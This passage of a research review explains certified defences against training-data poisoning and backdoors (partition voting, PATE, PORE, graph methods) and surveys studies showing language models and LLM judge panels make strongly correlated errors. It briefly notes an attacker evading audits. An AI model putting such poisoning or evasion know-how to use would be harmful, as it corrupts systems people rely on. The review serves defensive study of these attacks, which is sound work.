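The check was barely better than chance with features from the poisoned network and very good with features from an outside one. The true labels would not be available in practice. The last row uses the same network design as the first, so it only shows that the poison caused the problem.

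Even with the outside features, the researchers' best audit left about a quarter of the attack in place on three of the four pairs of classes tested. An attacker who knew the audits evaded that type of audit first. Dey and Islam also found that a higher detection score did not always lead to a safer model after retraining, so the scores above measure the quality of the check, not the protection it gives.

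### One poisoned example, one vote

If no outside network exists for the data at hand, another way to keep models from sharing the same poison is to train them on separate data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains one classifier on each and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed function of each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part it joins, so adding an example changes only one part and the classifier trained on it.

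This gives a provable limit on the harm. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for "cat" into one for "dog":

| Poisoned examples added | Cat | Dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 | cat |
| 7 | 23 | 21 | cat |
| 8 | 22 | 22 | cat, which comes first in the list of classes |
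| 9 | 21 | 23 | dog |

The model therefore still classifies the photograph as a cat whichever eight examples the attacker adds. In general, the vote withstands a number of added examples equal to half the gap in votes between the top two classes, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one is subtracted from the gap first. Removing an example counts the same as adding one. Altering an example counts as two changes, since it may move to another part, so the limit here is four altered images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

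The guarantee is that the answer will not change, even if it is wrong. If 45 of the 50 classifiers mistake a dog in a blurred photograph for a cat, the wrong answer is very stable. Levine and Feizi train each classifier with a different random seed because this makes the classifiers' outputs less correlated and the vote more accurate.

By the same arithmetic, three classifiers trained on separate data can withstand only one poisoned example, even when their vote is unanimous. A second could affect another model and change the majority.

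### Less data for each model

Using more models can protect against more poisoned examples, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed for half the test images |
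|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Nine images are far fewer than the 50 that Carlini planted in his smallest attacks on the same dataset. Using 250 models instead of 50 made the guarantee worse, because the weaker models disagreed more and the gap between the top two classes shrank.

A variant of the method lets every model see all the images but only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, the vote then reached 89.0% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels for half the test images. This large improvement comes from learning useful features from unlabelled images. However, the guarantee assumes that the attacker can change only labels, so it would not apply to Carlini's attacker, who would add images to the data that all the models share.

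*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the scheme's guarantee by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both schemes come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided they use the learning method that needs the least data. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that learn more from fewer examples, rather than from better voting.

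### PATE: separate teachers for privacy

Papernot and colleagues introduced a similar design to protect privacy, called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). Suppose a hospital wants to release a model without revealing whose records it was trained on. PATE splits the records into separate sets and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and a "student" model learns from those labels. The hospital releases only the student.

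*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) argues that a prediction shared by most of the teachers should not depend on any single training example. If 190 of 250 teachers choose one label and 40 choose another, deleting one patient's record can at most change the vote to 189 against 41. PATE adds random noise to the counts to hide even that difference. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) describes an improved version in which the teachers give a label only when they strongly agree.

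PATE is thus a form of agreement-based pseudo-labelling in which the labellers have no training data in common. It wasn't designed as a defence against poisoning, but the same arithmetic applies. Without the noise, a vote of 190 to 40 would withstand at least 74 poisoned records. An attacker could still influence which examples get enough agreement to be labelled, and could add examples to the public data that the student learns from.

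The formal privacy guarantee protects against poisoning less well than the vote does, because it limits the effect of a single record and weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Carlini notes that a related defence that adds noise during training works only against attacks with fewer than about three to five examples.

PATE also has to divide the data among many teachers, which Papernot and colleagues list as a limit of their results. They expect tasks with more classes to need more teachers. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), one later method avoids the split by having the nearest labelled examples vote in place of trained teachers.

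### Dividing a table that is nearly empty

The loss of data from splitting it among models is especially severe for a rating table. The recommender tests added 28 fake accounts to MovieLens-100K. A vote can withstand 28 poisoned accounts only if the top choice leads by at least 56 votes, so even a unanimous vote needs 57 models to rule out a tie. Each model would then learn from 16 or 17 real users and about 1,750 ratings, roughly one per film. A larger table would not help if the attack grew in proportion. On MovieLens-1M, a 3% attack means 181 fake accounts and 363 models, which again leaves each model about 17 real users.

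The table has to be split by account, because if it were split by individual rating, a single fake account with 106 ratings would reach about 48 of the 57 models. But splitting by account brings back the problem of untrained user vectors, which is why Triple Cooperative Defense kept one shared table. Only one of the 57 models could make recommendations for any given person, so the models could not vote. A defender could avoid this by fitting each user's vector after training, using that user's own ratings and fixed film vectors, but each model's film vectors would still rest on about one rating each.

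*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) samples overlapping random groups of users and trains a separate recommender on each. Each recommender makes suggestions only to users in its group, and the system recommends the items that a user's recommenders suggest most often. The method guarantees that at least r of a user's top N recommendations survive any attack with a given number of fake accounts. Jia and colleagues report that, without an attack, the system recommended about as well as an ordinary one.

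Choosing the group size involves the same compromise. With 28 fake accounts among 971, a random group of 20 has about a 55% chance of containing no fakes, but 20 users make a poor training set. A model trained on 200 users learns much more, but only about one in 700 groups of that size would contain no fakes.

Jia and colleagues designed their guarantee for attacks that spoil recommendations in general, and it protects less well against attacks that promote one item. If the method guarantees seven of a user's ten recommendations, the attacker's film can still take one of the other three places.

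The best evidence that pseudo-labels can make up for splitting sparse data comes from graphs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, when only some items have labels. On the Cora-ML dataset, dividing the labels among 80 models cut accuracy from 78.8% to about 40%, since each model had only around ten labels for seven classes. Each model then added pseudo-labels to its own part of the data, first by spreading known labels along the links and then by self-training. Across the main tests, which also covered attacks on the links, this typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% and kept the guarantee against poisoning.

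The guarantee holds because no model labels data for another. Triple Cooperative Defense passes labels between its models in every epoch, so a single poisoned model could influence the others even if each had its own users. Isolating the models would end this exchange and risk confirmation bias within each one.

The method of Gosch and colleagues also relies on information that the attacker cannot change. To guard against false labels, it uses the links between items, which usually connect items of the same class. A table of ratings contains nothing comparable, because the attacker falsifies the same ratings that serve as evidence. Descriptions of the films, such as genre or cast, might serve the purpose if the attacker cannot edit them.

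## How often independently built models make the same mistake

Training models on separate data stops one poisoned example from reaching all of them, but they can still make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied shared mistakes mostly in large language models, because hundreds of them, from many companies, have answered the same test questions. Direct measurements on recommender systems are much rarer.

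### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions that both got wrong. This leaves out correct answers, on which two good models agree simply because both are good.

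| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

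Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models matched more often. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The most accurate models, which one would most like to combine, therefore make the most similar mistakes.

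The random rate in the table assumes that models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, but Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that they don't. GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when the options were in random order. Two models with such a habit would match more often by luck, so Ding built a stricter baseline by shuffling each model's own wrong answers across questions. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those (67%, against 31% for the baseline). The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the wrong answers matched on 6 of 12 questions, which could still be chance.

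Two models can fail on the same questions, and when they do, they can also choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure captures only how often the wrong answers match. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine language models failed on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.39. The table combines the two effects for the earlier example of two recommenders that each predict the right score, out of five, 80% of the time. It shows what share of their agreed labels would be wrong.

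| | Fail on unrelated cells | Fail together, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong score in 25% of joint failures (chance) | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Same wrong score in 60% of joint failures | 3.6% | 8.0% |

If both effects are as strong as those found in language models, the labels that models agree on are wrong about five times as often as they would be if the models made mistakes independently. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks.

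### Misconceptions, faulty questions and shared data

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They attribute this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an option that looks right but isn't. The 87% is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. It is probably the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, and a question that only one model missed would then count as 100%.

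They also examined the ten hardest questions, each answered correctly by at most one of the 15 models. Two concerned a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. In two others the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tend to prefer a concrete answer. One depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. Another had a faulty option that gave a figure as thirty percent in words and 10% in numerals.

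Faulty questions can make models look more alike than they are. Ding found a question whose listed answer was B, but all four models in the comparison answered D. If D is actually correct, the test counts four correct answers as a shared mistake. Ding thought only a minority of the questions had such problems.

Shared training data could explain why models make the same mistakes, but companies keep most of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't easily test this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the effect of shared data only for small classifiers, called probes, which they trained to judge from a language model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They used 15 openly available language models. The two probes in a pair normally learned from the same labelled claims. When the researchers trained them on separate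 halves instead, the correlation between their errors fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. The probes accepted the same false claims about as often as before.

The shared labels therefore explained little of the correlation, and most of it must have come from the claims themselves or from what the underlying language models had already learned. For one type of probe, using separate halves also raised the error rate of the better probe in a pair from 18.6% to 21.0%.

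### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often use panels of language models to grade the output of other models, on the theory that the judges will correct one another's mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven companies. Each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

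The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, it is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k, but if the measurements are correlated, averaging divides it only by n. Kohli's panel had k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The table gives n for other panels.

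| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.22 |
| Any number | no limit | at most 10 | at most 2.56 | at most 1.25 |

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. The correlation between judges from the same company was only 0.047 higher than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven companies had only 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

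Some of the correlation arises because certain sentence pairs are hard for everyone, but that can't be the whole explanation. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kind of data, while the nine models supplied only 2.67 even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Some of Kohli's models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

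### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs, which don't determine how a larger group behaves. Suppose three models each get 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and every pair has nine wrong answers in common. Independent errors would give the same overlap, so the correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective votes. But the nine shared errors could fall on the same questions for every pair or on different ones:

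| | Same nine questions for every pair | Different nine for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 9 | 0 |
| Exactly two models wrong | 0 | 27 |
| Majority vote right | 91 | 73 |
| At least one model right | 91 | 100 |

If the errors were fully independent, the vote would be right on about 78 questions. Under an agreement rule, the first arrangement gives wrong labels only to models that were already wrong, which reinforces their errors but does no new damage, while the second gives them only to models that had the right answer.

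Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, can solve at most 94.8%. The best single model solved 83.6%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of problems, and the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew with the number of language models. Because the 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

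The form of the question has a large effect on this rate. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With four options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions. With so many models and so few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Ratings on a five-point scale are closer to the multiple-choice case, so if one of several recommenders nearly always had the right score, that would be little evidence that they make different mistakes.

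### When a vote loses to the best model

If models made independent errors, a majority vote would usually beat every member of the panel. In these tests it seldom did:

| Study | Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
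| Kohli | Choosing the better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on the first task, 22 points more than the real panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges added only 0.2 points.

The vote was wrong on 48 of the 305 questions on Colombian law. All 15 models were wrong on only five of those, and at least one model answered each of the other 43 correctly.

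Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because finding the best model requires an answer key. The 15-model vote beat 11 of its members and did about ten points better than the average one, so someone without a key could reasonably prefer the vote. A recommender under attack lacks a reliable key, because the recorded ratings it would use include the attacker's.

A vote can also fail because some members are less accurate than others. Chen compared the votes of all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models with each group's best member. On average the vote did worse, by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on an easier mix, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Chen then compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best one. The errors of the different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80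 for the repeated answers, and their vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. Variety therefore helps when the models are about equally accurate. The three recommenders in Triple Cooperative Defense have the same design, so they should be about equally accurate, but they also have little variety.

Gorbett and colleagues show why a little more variety often changes so little. Let two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The probability that both accept the claim is

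p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, they accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 20% reduces it to 9.8%.

In their data, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the rate of shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs differed far more, with rates from 0.5% to 29%.

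### What agreement is worth as a signal

An agreement rule, unlike a vote, skips the cases where models disagree, so it is fairer to judge it by the accuracy of the agreed answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. On the other 681 pairs, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore cut the error rate from 28% across all pairs to 9%, but if the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

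Agreement is a weaker signal when all the answers come from one model. Ding's main study collected 265,000 answers by having 53 participants in a graduate computer science course ask models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. On the science questions, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of such cases. Across the models and tests, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.20 to 0.59.

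The science questions were much harder than Kohli's sentence pairs, so the gap between 48% and 9% doesn't measure the effect of using nine models instead of one. Still, three recommenders that differ mainly in their random starting values are more like one model answering repeatedly than a panel of models from seven companies.

### Measurements on recommenders

The most direct evidence on recommenders compares different kinds of algorithm. In *When recommenders fail* (2012), Ekstrand and Riedl studied the predictions of several well-known algorithms on a MovieLens dataset with 10 million ratings. In many cases where one algorithm got a rating wrong, another got it right. Ekstrand later calculated the correlations between different algorithms' errors in his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Recommender Engineering* (2014). The agreement rule doesn't require the three recommenders to have the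 same design, so a defender could combine, for example, matrix factorisation with methods that compare users or items directly, although all of them would still learn from the attacker's ratings.

Variants of a single algorithm seem to differ much less. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (Schmidt and Hahn, 2020) compared versions of one recommender with different settings and found that most of them made nearly the same items available to users. It did not measure errors.

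Coscrato and Bridge's comparison, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of the correlation ρ between the errors of models that differ only in their starting values. Averaging their matrix factorisation models lowered the typical error on MovieLens from 0.840 to 0.829 stars. If these are root-mean-square errors, the usual measure, the average's squared error was 97.4% of a single model's. For five models with equally large errors, this share is 1/5 + 4ρ/5, so ρ ≈ 0.97. Five such models give 1.03 effective votes, and three give 1.02.

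Part of that correlation comes from users' inconsistent ratings, which every model misses in the same way. But even if this inconsistency accounted for 80% of the squared error, the correlation between the remaining errors would still be about 0.84. This estimate applies to unpoisoned data and unrounded scores. In Triple Cooperative Defense, the models also train on different pseudo-labels, which could make them differ more, or less, as suggested earlier.

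The closest parallel among language models is Kim and colleagues' third test, in which 20 models scored 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. An error was the difference between a model's score and a human's. The errors of two typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the human rater's own quirks, which affect every model's error in the same way.

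These results make it hard to assume that three recommenders trained on one table make independent mistakes. The language models' errors were strongly correlated even though the models had different developers and often different designs. The recommenders share a design and a dataset. But we can't assume their errors are correlated to the same degree, because language models learn from vast amounts of text and may share misconceptions that a ratings table could not teach.

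None of these studies included an attacker either. All three recommenders could still predict a 5 for the target item even if their errors had a low correlation over the whole table.

Finding such shared errors without trustworthy labels is difficult. Gorbett and colleagues found some by giving two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, but this check proved errors amounting to only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims. It has no obvious counterpart for ratings, since a user who gives one film a 5 can give any other film a 5 as well.
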